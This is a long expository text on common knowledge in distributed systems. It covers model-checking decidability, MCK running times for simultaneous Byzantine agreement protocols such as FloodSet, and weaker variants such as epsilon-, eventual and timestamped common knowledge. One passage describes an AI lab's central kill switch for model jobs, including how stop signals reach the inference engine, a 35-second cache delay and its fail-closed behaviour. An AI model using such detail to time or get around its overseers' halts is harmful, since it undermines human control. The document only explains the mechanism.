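Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express whether a group has any strategy that achieves a goal. Researchers had believed for some time that checking ATL formulas is undecidable for agents with perfect recall and incomplete information, but they relied on a personal communication. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* proves this formally, again by a reduction from Turing machines.

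In the earlier models, the set of runs reflects the agents' protocol, so the protocol is assumed to be common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) instead lets the modeller specify what agents know about each other's strategies by listing chains such as "abc", which means that a knows that b knows c's strategy. If c's strategy is common knowledge in a group, the list contains every chain of group members that ends in c, so it is infinite.

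The first illustration is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In a simplified position, player b holds a 1 and player c holds a 2, and the players have to play the 1 first. Player a can tell c about the 2 and leave b to work out that she must hold the 1. But b can work this out only if she knows a's strategy, and a can rely on her doing so only if a knows that b knows the strategy.

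For some tasks, no finite list of chains is enough. Suppose two agents have the inputs 0 and 1, have exchanged them reliably, and must agree on one. Agent a always picks the smaller number but doesn't announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is common knowledge.

Sierra Miranda and Studer's language has "next" but no "until". Checking formulas without the common knowledge operator is decidable, because a formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on chains of at most k + 2 agents. With the common knowledge operator, chains of every length can matter, and Sierra Miranda and Studer leave open whether the check is decidable. The problem is easy if every agent's strategy is common knowledge, because the strategies and the list are then the same at every point in the reachable set, and a program only has to search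 finitely many histories. The hard cases are those where the agents know only some strategies, or know them only to some depth. Van der Meyden and Shilov's theorem implies that adding "until" would make the check undecidable.

### What undecidability does not rule out

These theorems rule out a program that gives the right answer for every system, but it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular one. If the requirement is that some fact must be common knowledge whenever a given condition holds, a program can check all histories of length 1, then all those of length 2, and so on. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it may run forever if the system meets the requirement.

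A person or an AI prover may still be able to show that a particular protocol is correct, for example with the induction rule, which worked for the timestamped order to halt even though that system has unlimited histories. But no sound proof system can prove every requirement that holds. If one could, a program could search for a proof and a violation at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed, which would make the problem decidable.

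Engineers can also avoid the common-knowledge operator in some of the most important requirements. The reactor requirement was "if any agent is halting, it is common knowledge that all three are halting". By Proposition 4 of Halpern and Moses, this is equivalent to "if any agent is halting, all three are", as long as each agent's view shows whether it is halting. The second formula contains no knowledge operators, so a program can check it in any finite-state model, whatever the agents remember. If the agents also halt only when there is a hazard, the same reasoning shows that the hazard is common knowledge whenever they halt.

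The operator is harder to avoid while engineers are still designing the protocol. They may want to know whether the hazard ever becomes common knowledge, and how soon, because the answers determine whether any rule for halting together can work. The table shows where a program can answer such questions.

| Assumptions | Language | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state system; agents have current observations, a clock or bounded memory | time, K and C | decidable |
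| Perfect recall with a clock | C and "next", but no "until" | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall with a clock | C and "until" | undecidable, even for non-nested formulas |
| Perfect recall without a clock | C, no temporal operators | undecidable |
| Perfect recall, with or without a clock | K and "until", but no C | decidable; each alternation beyond the first adds an exponential |
| Perfect recall with a clock, all communication by simultaneous broadcast | linear time, K and C | in PSPACE |
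| Perfect recall with a clock, no learning | time, K and C | in PSPACE |
| Perfect recall without a clock, no learning | time, K and C | unknown |
| Gossip calls without a clock | non-nested formulas with C | decidable |
| Gossip calls without a clock | nested formulas with C for pairs | apparently unknown |
| Perfect recall with a clock | the fixed-point fragment of Bozianu and colleagues | decidable, non-elementary |
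| Perfect recall with a clock, known probabilities | knowledge, probability and unlimited time | undecidable |
| Planning in dynamic epistemic logic | goals about knowledge | undecidable in general; decidable with commutativity, by Burigana and colleagues' account |
| Partial knowledge of strategies, perfect recall with a clock | K and "next" | decidable |
| Partial knowledge of strategies, perfect recall with a clock | K, C and "next" | open as of October 2025 |

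## What the check costs for real consensus protocols

Alpturer and colleagues measured how long the model checker MCK takes on protocols for simultaneous Byzantine agreement. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, here 0 or 1, and up to t of them may fail. All the non-faulty agents must decide on the same value in the same round, and at least one agent must have started with that value. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) mentions aircraft actuators and the fair release of stock market information as examples of where this matters. "Byzantine" originally meant that agents may behave arbitrarily, but researchers also use the name when agents can only crash, as in the examples below.

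### Common belief among the non-faulty agents

In the rule that Alpturer and colleagues test, an agent decides on a value as soon as it believes that the non-faulty agents have common belief that some agent started with that value. If both values qualify, the agent picks the lower one.

The group contains only the non-faulty agents because a crashed agent learns nothing more and takes no action. If a crashed agent still counted as a member, its ignorance could prevent common knowledge, even though the others can act together without that agent.

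Which agents belong to this group varies from run to run, and an agent may not know whether it belongs. An agent that will crash in round 3 counts as faulty from the start, but can't know this in round 1. If a fault stops an agent's messages from going out, it may not notice that either. The rule therefore uses a weaker notion than knowledge. Agent i believes a fact if it knows that the fact holds provided that i itself is non-faulty:

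B_i(fact) = K_i(if i is non-faulty, then the fact holds).

Common belief means that every non-faulty agent believes the fact, every non-faulty agent believes that every non-faulty agent believes it, and so on. In the picture of dots and lines, a step along agent i's line now counts only if i is non-faulty at both ends. A faulty agent can believe something false, but whatever the non-faulty agents commonly believe is true, as long as at least one agent is non-faulty.

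An agent that discovers it is faulty believes everything, because it has ruled out every point at which it is non-faulty. Under the rule, it then decides at once. This doesn't violate the requirements, which cover only non-faulty agents, but it can slow the others down. Van der Meyden gives an example in which the agents' messages reveal whether they have decided. A faulty agent that carried on as if nothing were wrong could give the others more information and let them decide sooner.

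Some earlier work defined the group as the agents that have not failed yet, rather than those that never fail. Van der Meyden proves that, for crashes and lost messages, both definitions lead to the same task. Suppose that two agents have not failed yet and only one of them decides. There is another run with the same history so far in which neither ever fails. Each agent has the same view in both runs and therefore acts the same way. In the second run, then, one non-faulty agent decides without the other. A correct protocol rules this out, so an agent that will fail later still acts together with the others until it fails.

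The rule follows from the same reasoning as Proposition 4 of Halpern and Moses. Van der Meyden proves that, in any correct protocol, an agent that decides on a value has the belief the rule requires. Conversely, agents that follow the rule reach agreement correctly. If their messages don't reveal which value they have decided on, no other protocol with the same information exchange never decides later than the rule and sometimes decides earlier. A checker can therefore find unnecessary delays by looking for points where agents have the required belief but have not decided yet.

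This comparison is useful because real protocols rarely send everything the agents know. In a full-information protocol, agents send their complete state in every round and remember every message, which lets them decide as early as possible. But their states can grow exponentially with time, and under some fault models the agents have to solve NP-hard problems in every round.

### FloodSet

FloodSet is a simple protocol from Nancy Lynch's 1996 textbook *Distributed Algorithms*. Each agent keeps a set of the values it has seen, starting with its own. In every round, it sends this set to all the others and adds any values it receives. After round t+1, it decides on the lowest value in its set.

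The agents wait for t+1 rounds because at most t of them can crash, which guarantees at least one round without a crash. In that round, all the working agents receive the same messages and end up with the same set of values. Their sets stay the same from then on, because no agent has a new value to pass on.

A check with MCK showed that three agents with up to two crashes (t = 2) already satisfy the common-belief condition at time 2, although one would expect them to satisfy it no earlier than time t+1 = 3.

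Suppose agent a starts with 0, agents b and c start with 1, and a crashes in round 1 after its message has reached only b. Now b has seen both values and c has seen only 1. In round 2, b sends c the set of values it has seen. If the message arrives, both hold the same set. If b crashes first, c is the only agent left, so no disagreement is possible.

The same holds for every pattern of crashes. If the working agents hold different sets after two rounds, at least one agent crashed in each round. But that leaves at most one working agent, so there can't be two different sets. After two rounds, any working agent that has seen 0 therefore knows that all the working agents have seen it. Since they share a clock, it follows by the induction rule that this is common knowledge among them.

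One round is not enough to give the agents common knowledge that one of them started with 0. Suppose a starts with 0, b and c start with 1, and nobody crashes, so all three have seen 0 after round 1. Agent c can't rule out that a crashed after sending its message only to c. In that case b would have seen only 1, and couldn't rule out that all three started with 1. These two steps lead to a point where nobody started with 0, so the agents don't have common knowledge that someone did.

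In general, Alpturer and colleagues found that the agents satisfy the condition at time n-1 if t is at least n-1. This saves one round if all but one of the agents may crash, and two if all of them may. For smaller t, the usual t+1 rounds are necessary. The practical gain is small, and a construction that Dolev, Reischuk and Strong published in 1990 already yields a protocol that stops at time n-1. But checking a textbook protocol with MCK revealed the unnecessary round without anyone working out a proof.

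### Letting the program write the condition

The decision rule is a knowledge-based program, which contains tests such as "if I believe that the non-faulty agents have common belief". No computer can run such a program directly, so to implement it, someone has to replace each test with a condition on the agent's own variables that is true at exactly the same points as the test.

MCK can do this automatically, a process called synthesis. The engineer writes the protocol with gaps for the conditions and states which formula about knowledge each condition must match. For three agents and at most one crash, MCK filled the round 1 gaps with "false", so no agent decides in that round, and the round 2 gaps with "this agent has seen the value". With clock semantics, every program of the kind MCK accepts has exactly one implementation.

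Synthesis takes longer than checking a condition that someone has already written down. Alpturer and colleagues therefore suggest using it on very small systems, guessing the general pattern from the results, and testing the guess on slightly larger systems with the model checker. A proof must then cover the remaining cases.

### Running times

Alpturer and colleagues ran MCK on a computer with a 3.7 GHz six-core Intel Core i5 processor and 32 GB of memory, although MCK uses only one core. They stopped each run after ten minutes. The counting version of FloodSet in the table sends the same messages, but each agent also records how many messages it received in the latest round.

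| Agents (n) | Maximum crashes (t) | FloodSet, checking | FloodSet, synthesis | Counting version, checking | Counting version, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 4 | 2 | 2.1 s | 8.2 s | 23 s | 2 min 1 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 5 min 40 s | 28 s | timed out |
| 5 | 1 | 6.2 s | 26 s | timed out | timed out |
| 5 | 5 | 72 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
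| 6 | 1 | 73 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| 6 | 2 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |

If each agent also remembers its previous count, checking takes four to five minutes for three agents and times out for four. The protocol that Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses published in 1990 keeps track of several sets of faulty agents. MCK checks it in under a second for two agents but times out for three, even if the model covers only one round.

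A longer time limit would not have helped much. In early tests, a few more cases finished within five hours, but many were still running after two days.

The main problem is the size of the model. In every round, n agents send n(n-1) messages, and each piece of information that an agent stores adds variables. Alpturer and colleagues note that binary decision diagrams can usually handle only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. The number of rounds made little difference to the checking time. With three agents that remember two counts, checking four rounds took about as long as checking one.

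Synthesis can be slow even without the common-knowledge operator. Alpturer and colleagues also tried a version of the task in which the agents must agree but may decide at different times. The rule for this version doesn't use the operator, but synthesis still timed out at four agents, even for the simpler of the two protocols they tested.

### Why checking only the agents' behaviour is faster

MCK can check much larger systems if the formula contains no knowledge operators. With five agents and up to four crashes, it took 2 minutes 5 seconds to check that the Dwork-Moses protocol meets the requirements for simultaneous Byzantine agreement. The check of what the agents know had timed out with three agents.

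The faster method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a formula true. The formula describes a run of limited length that violates a requirement, for example because one agent decides a round before the others. Any values the solver finds describe such a run, and if none exist, no run within the length limit violates the requirement.

This works because a single run is enough to show that agents have failed to decide together. It isn't enough to show that they waited too long, because the program must then find a point where they have common belief but don't decide, and they have common belief there only if the fact holds throughout the reachable set. A SAT solver can find one point with a given property, but it isn't designed to confirm that every point on every possible path has it, so Alpturer and colleagues couldn't use this method for the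 common-knowledge fixed point.

As with the reactor's halting rule, checking behaviour is enough to show that a protocol is safe. The slower check helps determine whether the agents could have decided sooner.

### Are there faster checkers?

No checker published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have solved this scaling problem for common knowledge. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (2025) compares a new tool with MCMAS, but only on formulas about what agents can achieve, not what they know.

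Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, prove that checking what individual agents know is PSPACE-complete if the model is stored as binary decision diagrams, even without common knowledge or any change over time. The proof starts from another PSPACE-complete problem, which is deciding whether a formula that alternates between "for all values of these variables" and "there are values of those variables" is true. It assigns an agent to each block of variables and lets that agent see everything except its own block, so "the agent knows that" means "for all values of the block".

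In benchmarks, the diagrams still do better than lists of points, and Behnke and colleagues recommend describing the system in compressed form without listing the points first.

Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022) avoid the diagrams in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They translate questions about what agents know during a program into ordinary logic with quantifiers and pass the result to an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with reasoning about things like numbers. They have automated this for several well-known examples.

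### Proofs for every number of agents

MCK's results for five agents don't prove anything about fifty. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves by hand, for every n and t, that FloodSet agents first have common knowledge of a starting value at time T = min(t+1, n-1), assuming that agents can fail only by crashing. This matches what MCK found.

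They also proved that counting messages helps only when an agent receives none from anyone else. All the others must then have crashed, so the agent can decide at once. Otherwise the agents have to wait until time T, even if they remember the counts from every round.

Agents can often decide earlier by using information about when crashes happened. Suppose up to five of ten agents may crash, and everyone notices that three crashed in round 1. At most two more can crash, so at least one of rounds 2 to 4 passes without a crash. The agents can therefore decide after round 4 instead of round 6. Dwork and Moses call two of the three crashes in round 1 "wasted", because a single crash would have been enough to disrupt that round. More generally, at any point the working agents could identify a certain number of crashes by pooling their information. The waste is the largest amount by which that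 number ever exceeds the number of rounds so far. Their protocol decides at time T minus the waste, and no protocol can decide earlier.

Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues designed SendWaste, a protocol that uses fewer resources because agents don't keep track of who has crashed. In each round, each agent makes an estimate by subtracting the round number from the number of messages missing in that round, and sends the others its highest estimate so far. Agents using SendWaste decide at most one round later than those using the Dwork-Moses protocol. The table compares the protocols, counting any single number in a message as one unit of size.

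| Protocol | What agents send | When they can decide | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | values seen | time T | constant |
| Counting FloodSet | values seen | time T, or as soon as an agent hears from nobody else | constant |
| Vectorized FloodSet | newly learned pairs of agent and starting value | after T - max(1, number of starting values still unknown) | up to order n |
| SendWaste | values seen and estimated waste | time T minus the estimate | constant |
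| Dwork-Moses | newly discovered faulty agents, and whether any agent started with 0 | time T minus the waste | up to order t |

The original Vectorized FloodSet also waits longer than necessary, because it always takes t+1 rounds. If an agent doesn't know another's starting value after round 1, the other must have crashed in that round. The agent can therefore count the unknown values to learn how many crashes have already happened and can't disrupt later rounds.

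### Automatic methods for any number of agents

Ideally, a program would check a protocol for every number of agents at once. Apt and Kozen proved in the 1980s that this problem is undecidable in general, even for simple safety requirements, but it is decidable for restricted kinds of system.

One approach uses threshold automata, which count how many agents are at each stage of the protocol instead of tracking each one. The agents move on when a count reaches a threshold, which may depend on n and t. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) applies this approach to FloodMin, a relative of FloodSet in which each agent keeps only the smallest value it has received. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) adds steps the agents take together and identifies conditions under which the check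 is decidable.

These methods check how agents behave but not what they know. They can therefore show that a protocol is safe for every n and t, but not that its agents decide as early as possible.

A few methods check knowledge directly for any number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses cutoffs. A cutoff is a number of agents such that, if a formula holds for systems up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. Only finitely many systems then need checking, and the paper checks them with MCMAS. The technique applies to a class of systems with interleaved actions, but FloodSet agents all act in the same round.

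*Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (Stan and Lin, 2021) represents each state as a string. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, "mcm" means that the first and third children are muddy and the second is clean. A finite automaton, a simple machine that reads strings one symbol at a time, can describe which states each child can't tell apart, however many children there are.

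With this representation, the check is decidable if the number of announcements is fixed, but undecidable if the formula can repeat an announcement without limit. The muddy children puzzle requires unlimited repetition because the number of rounds depends on how many children are muddy. Stan and Lin's program tries to learn an automaton that describes the order in which the announcements eliminate states. If such an automaton exists, the program finds it and finishes. The program took 36 seconds to check a card puzzle for any number of cards. But the language has no common-knowledge operator, so it can't express the decision rule for simultaneous Byzantine agreement.

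Proof assistants can handle any number of agents, as long as a person or an AI system supplies the proof. Cignarale and colleagues formalised their gossip model in Lean with the number of agents as a variable, and the AI tool Aristotle wrote parts of the code. Their proofs cover properties of knowledge and belief, so this approach can cover more than how agents behave.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) proposes an AI agent that would translate new consensus protocols into Lean and prove that they are safe in every execution of the model. The agent would use feedback from failed attempts to improve the proof or look for a flaw in the protocol. People would still have to check that the Lean version matches the intended protocol and its assumptions about failures.

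## Weaker knowledge for agents that may act at different times

The reactor agents need common knowledge only because halting at different moments does damage. An engineer should therefore first ask what goes wrong if only some agents act, or if some act late. If one of three agents searching the scientific literature in parallel stops early, the others only waste some computation, so each can stop as soon as it has a reason to, whatever it knows about the other two.

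When stopping alone is safe, someone outside the group can also impose the stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can cut off a job as one of the ways the company contains its models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring software sends the job's identifier to the central system, and the inference engine then refuses the job's next request for model output. The report attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache in the authorisation step. If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests for model output until the service is back.

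The agents in a stopped job don't have to agree to the stop or know anything about one another. But the same switch wouldn't protect the reactor, because the engine could reject the cooling agent's request half a minute before it rejected the heating agent's, and the vessel would overheat.

Engineers may also be able to rebuild the reactor so that it is safe to stop the feed first, then the heating, then the cooling, with pauses of any length in between. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) restates a result by Ben-Zvi and Moses about such ordered actions. The feed agent has to know about the hazard, the heating agent has to know that the feed agent knows, and the cooling agent has to know that the heating agent knows this, or K_cool(K_heat(K_feed(hazard))). These three levels of knowledge are enough, and the agents can reach them by passing one message down the line.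 If the network loses that message, the shutdown stays incomplete, but the agents never halt in the wrong order.

### Acting within ε seconds of one another

Now suppose that the vessel tolerates a gap of up to ε seconds between the first halt and the last. The matching state is ε-common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define it in two steps:

- E^ε(fact) holds if some interval of ε seconds contains the present moment, and each agent knows the fact at some time in that interval.
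- C^ε(fact), ε-common knowledge, is the greatest solution of X = E^ε(fact and X).

This is the equation for common knowledge with E^ε in place of E. The induction rule also carries over. If a condition P always implies E^ε(P and fact), then P implies C^ε(fact).

A broadcast can produce this state even if its delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every broadcast reaches all the agents, including the sender, between L and L + ε seconds after it is sent. An agent that receives "halt" knows that all the agents receive it within ε seconds of one another, and that each of them will know this too. The order is therefore ε-common knowledge from L seconds after sending, and the agents can halt on receipt without needing clocks.

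When R2 sends D2 a message that takes either 0 or ε seconds to arrive, they never attain common knowledge that R2 sent it, but they have ε-common knowledge of this as soon as it is sent. They can halve the gap between their actions if R2 waits ε/2 seconds after sending before it acts and D2 acts on receipt. D2 then acts either ε/2 seconds before R2 or ε/2 seconds after.

Unlike common knowledge, ε-common knowledge of a fact doesn't guarantee that the fact is true now. If a valve opens and closes again within the interval, all the agents may know at one time that it is open and at another that it is closed, so E^ε can hold for both facts. Engineers can avoid this by checking stable facts, which stay true once they become true. For example, they can check "the sensor showed a hazard at 12:00" instead of "there is a hazard," which can become false.

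### Acting eventually

Some joint actions have no deadline. For example, two databases may both have to record a payment, but no harm is done if one does so an hour after the other. For such cases, Halpern and Moses define E^◇(fact), which holds if each agent knows the fact at some time in the run. Eventual common knowledge, C^◇(fact), is the greatest solution of X = E^◇(fact and X).

A network that delivers every message, however late, is enough for eventual common knowledge. An agent that receives a broadcast knows that every other agent has received it or will, and that they will all know this. But such a network can't produce ε-common knowledge of the message for any ε, because that requires a limit on the delay.

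Halpern and Moses prove that if the network can lose messages, the two generals cannot coordinate their attacks even when they may attack at different times. If a protocol guarantees that whenever one general attacks, the other eventually will too, then neither ever attacks. As in the original problem, the proof assumes that neither attacks if no messages arrive.

That assumption suggests a solution for agents that have to stop. Halpern and Moses describe two agents with perfectly synchronised clocks and an unreliable link. Each agent sends "OK" at time 0, and again at each later tick if all the other's messages so far have arrived. When a message goes missing, the agent that was expecting it stops sending, and the other notices a tick later. With ε set to one tick, the loss of a message then becomes ε-common knowledge, which the agents attain only because communication failed.

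The reactor agents could build a shutdown rule on this. Each sends "OK" to the other two every second. An agent that sees a hazard, or misses an "OK", halts and sends nothing more. The others miss its next "OK" and halt a second later. The rule works however many messages the network loses, because the network can't deliver an "OK" that nobody sent. The rule doesn't contradict the theorem, because here the agents do halt if no messages arrive. OpenAI's system uses the same default when it refuses requests during a failure.

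The drawback is unnecessary shutdowns. Three agents exchange six messages a second, so if the network loses one in a million, the plant stops about every two days. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would make these shutdowns far rarer, but the agents could then halt up to three seconds apart.

### Acting at the same reading of local clocks

Agents often act at an agreed time on their own clocks, which may differ slightly. K_i^T(fact) means that agent i knows the fact when its own clock reads T, and E^T(fact) means that K_i^T(fact) holds for every agent i. Timestamped common knowledge, C^T(fact), is the greatest solution of X = E^T(fact and X).

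In the earlier example, a timestamped order sent at 12:00:00 tells the reactor agents to halt at 12:00:05. If their clocks differ by up to 50 milliseconds and messages still take at most one second, each recipient has the order by the time its own clock reads 12:00:01.05. They can all work this out from the timestamp, so the order is timestamped common knowledge for 12:00:05, and the agents halt within 50 milliseconds of one another.

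Theorem 12 of Halpern and Moses relates timestamped common knowledge to the other forms. At time T on any agent's clock:

- If all clocks are guaranteed to show the same time, C^T(fact) is equivalent to C(fact).
- If all clocks are guaranteed to be within ε of one another, C^T(fact) implies C^ε(fact).
- If each clock is only guaranteed to read T at some time, C^T(fact) implies C^◇(fact).

A "clock" can also be a round counter. Halpern and Moses point out that when a protocol's rounds end at slightly different times for different agents, the agents attain timestamped common knowledge, with "the end of round k" as the timestamp. This affects how engineers should read the results for FloodSet and similar protocols, because the models treat each round as ending for all agents at once. On a real network, a verdict of "common knowledge after round 2" supports a decision in the same round, but the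 agents' actions can be as far apart in time as the ends of their rounds.

The table shows where agents can attain each state for a new fact, such as a sensor reading, that they wouldn't come to share if no messages arrived.

| State | Messages may get lost | All messages arrive, but with no time limit | All messages arrive within a time limit, but the exact delay is uncertain | The same, with timestamps and identical clocks |
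|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | no | no | no | yes |
| ε-common knowledge | no | no | yes, if arrival times differ by at most ε | yes |
| Eventual common knowledge | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Timestamped common knowledge | no | yes, if the clocks are round counters that wait for messages | yes, if the clocks differ by a limited amount | yes |

### Different limits for different pairs

A single ε sets the same time limit for every pair of agents, but an agent may have to start soon after one agent and long after another. In *Timely Common Knowledge*, Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a car wash. Robot L washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and robot R washes the right side in 6. Robot D then dries the whole car. It must start after both have finished, but at most 5 minutes after the first finishes, or the water leaves stains. L must therefore start at most 3 minutes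 before R and at most 7 minutes after it.

One shared condition can't capture what the robots need to know, because they act at different times and have different deadlines. Gonczarowski and Moses use three conditions, which depend on one another:

- x_L: L knows that the car is here, that x_R holds no later than 3 minutes from now, and that x_D holds no later than 9 minutes from now.
- x_R: R knows that the car is here, that x_L holds no later than 7 minutes from now, and that x_D holds no later than 11 minutes from now.
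- x_D: D knows that the car is here, that x_L first held at least 4 minutes ago, and that x_R first held at least 6 minutes ago.

Timely common knowledge is the greatest solution of all three together, and it is necessary and sufficient for the task. If the robots can solve the task, they solve it fastest when each acts as soon as its own condition holds.

Suppose that each robot notices a car within two minutes of its arrival but can't tell when the others do. The arrival may never become common knowledge, but the robots can still wash the car. R can start as soon as it sees the car, while L waits one minute and D waits eight. L and R then finish between 5 and 8 minutes after the car arrived, and D starts between 8 and 10 minutes after, which satisfies every limit.

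### Why checking every level is not enough

Ordinary common knowledge is equivalent to the infinite conjunction of its levels, but eventual common knowledge is not. A verifier can therefore prove every level, E^◇(fact), E^◇(E^◇(fact)), and so on, and still be wrong to conclude that the agents have eventual common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses show this with the two generals, using the fact "General A is in favour of attacking" and a run in which every messenger gets through and the generals acknowledge each other's messages for ever. The generals reach every finite depth of knowledge of this fact at some time in the run, so every level of the eventual hierarchy holds from the start. But they never have eventual common knowledge of it. They wouldn't have it if no messages arrived, and Halpern and Moses prove that messages can't create it on a network that may lose them.

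Every level can hold without the fixed point holding, because the generals reach different levels at different times. Even after a hundred deliveries, the general who sent the last message can't rule out that it was lost and that no more will arrive, in which case the higher levels would fail. So although every level holds in this run, the fixed point doesn't, because it requires the generals to know that every level holds, and neither ever knows this. This can't happen with ordinary common knowledge, because the agents know every level at the same moment.

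If the fact is stable and the agents remember everything, a deadline makes the conjunction and the fixed point agree, because the agents all know every level of ε-common knowledge by the same moment, ε seconds from now. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the same for timely common knowledge when every pair of agents has a finite limit. If the fact is unstable or the agents forget, the conjunction and the fixed point may differ even with a deadline, since an agent might know the fact at one time and the next level at another.

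A checker should therefore solve the fixed-point equation directly, by removing points step by step as it would for ordinary common knowledge. For infinite models, a proof by the induction rule is a safe alternative. Both methods still work when E^◇ replaces E.

### Is common knowledge really unattainable in practice?

The weaker states help explain how people and computers coordinate despite the impossibility theorems. Halpern and Moses also consider cases where agents treat something as common knowledge even though it strictly isn't. This may be harmless if the agents can never find out that they were wrong.

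They call this internal knowledge consistency. Suppose a rule specifies what each agent believes, given its history. The rule is internally consistent if we can pick out a set of the system's runs in which the agents' beliefs are always true and every history that an agent can have anywhere in the system occurs at least once.

For example, suppose R2 believes that the message is common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and D2 believes this on receipt. R2 may be wrong for up to ε seconds, while the message is on its way. But both beliefs are always true in the runs with immediate delivery, and those runs include every history that each processor could have, so neither will ever notice a mistake.

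However, a mistake that no agent notices can still do damage. Halpern and Moses compare the ε seconds to the "window of vulnerability" in a distributed database, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not. For example, take the version of the reactor in which the heating agent sends "halt" over a lossy network and nobody replies. Suppose each agent believes that the hazard is common knowledge as soon as it sees the hazard or receives the order. This rule is internally consistent, because we can keep just two of the five possibilities, "no hazard" and "hazard, both copies arrive", and every view that any agent can have still occurs in one of them. Yet if the network loses both copies, the heating agent halts alone.

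Internal consistency is therefore a good reason to use a simplified model when the engineer cares only about what the agents can observe. The engineer has to check separately for harm that the agents can't observe.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses instead propose a definition that ties each agent's knowledge to an event the agent can observe, such as sending or receiving a message. A fact is common knowledge between a sender and a receiver if she knows it when she sends the message, he knows it when he receives the message, each knows at that moment that the other knows it at theirs, and so on. These moments can be far apart. If a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes seven or eight hours, the content of its note is common knowledge in this sense.

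The events must co-occur, meaning that in every run either all of them happen or none does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that this is exactly what is needed for the content of a message to become common knowledge in their sense. The message may be delayed for an unknown length of time, provided it cannot get lost.

Their definition also suits a program, because the levels and the fixed point always agree here. The program searches runs instead of points, and links two runs if some agent has the same view in both when its event happens. A fact is common knowledge in a run if at least one of the events happens there, the events co-occur in every run the search reaches, and the fact holds whenever any of the events happens in those runs.

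In one of their examples, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends the other an emissary, who always arrives but takes one to two hours. Neither general has a clock, though both can recognise noon and sundown. Under the traditional definition, the good conditions don't become common knowledge before sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, the first general can start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second can start when the emissary arrives.

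The original theorems still hold, and Proposition 4 of Halpern and Moses still applies to agents that must never act even an instant apart. The generals can attack together because they both see the sun go down, and an emissary alone wouldn't give them a common moment. For the reactor, the new definition can justify preparing for the halt at different times, but the halt itself still needs a shared signal or clock.

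### Accepting a small probability of failure

Agents that can't get a guarantee may settle for a high probability. How well this works depends on what is probable. In the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, many levels of knowledge don't help the players coordinate.

In the reactor version, the game has two players, the heating agent and the cooling agent. Only the heating agent can see whether there is a hazard, and there usually isn't one. If there is, the heating agent's computer automatically sends a message, the cooling agent's computer confirms it, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If the agents halt together during a hazard, each gains M. An agent that halts alone loses L, which is larger than M. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected payoff,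 and the heating agent doesn't halt when there is no hazard.

1. If the cooling agent has received nothing, there is probably no hazard, and the heating agent is not halting. So the cooling agent doesn't halt either.
2. Suppose the heating agent has seen a hazard but received no confirmation. Either its own message got lost, with probability 1%, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99%. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the cooling agent isn't halting. Since L is larger than M, the heating agent doesn't halt.
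3. If the cooling agent has received one message but no second, the same calculation applies. Its confirmation probably got lost, so the heating agent probably isn't halting.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. Even after a hundred deliveries, when each agent has many levels of knowledge about what the other knows of the hazard, neither halts. A more reliable network wouldn't help, because the sender of the last message always thinks it probably got lost. Gonczarowski and Moses distinguish Rubinstein's game, where people can't reasonably behave as if they had common knowledge, from the problem of slightly uncertain delays, where they can.

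A better measure is common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced, also in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone considers it at least p likely, everyone considers it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. One way to establish this, similar to the induction rule, is to find a condition P that implies the fact and show that whenever P holds, every agent considers P at least p likely.

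Suppose the heating agent sends three copies of "halt" to each of the other two agents and asks for no reply. The network has an independent 1% chance of losing each copy, so each recipient has a 99.9999% chance of getting at least one. Let P be "there is a hazard, and both recipients have at least one copy". When P holds, the heating agent considers it about 99.9998% likely, and each recipient is slightly more confident because it knows that it has a copy itself. The hazard is therefore common p-belief with p = 99.9998%.

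These agents have less knowledge than Rubinstein's players. Their knowledge has only depth 1, because the heating agent can't rule out that one of the others received nothing. But they have good reason to halt, whereas in Rubinstein's game the hazard is never common p-belief for any p of 50% or more. A checker that counts levels of knowledge would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order.

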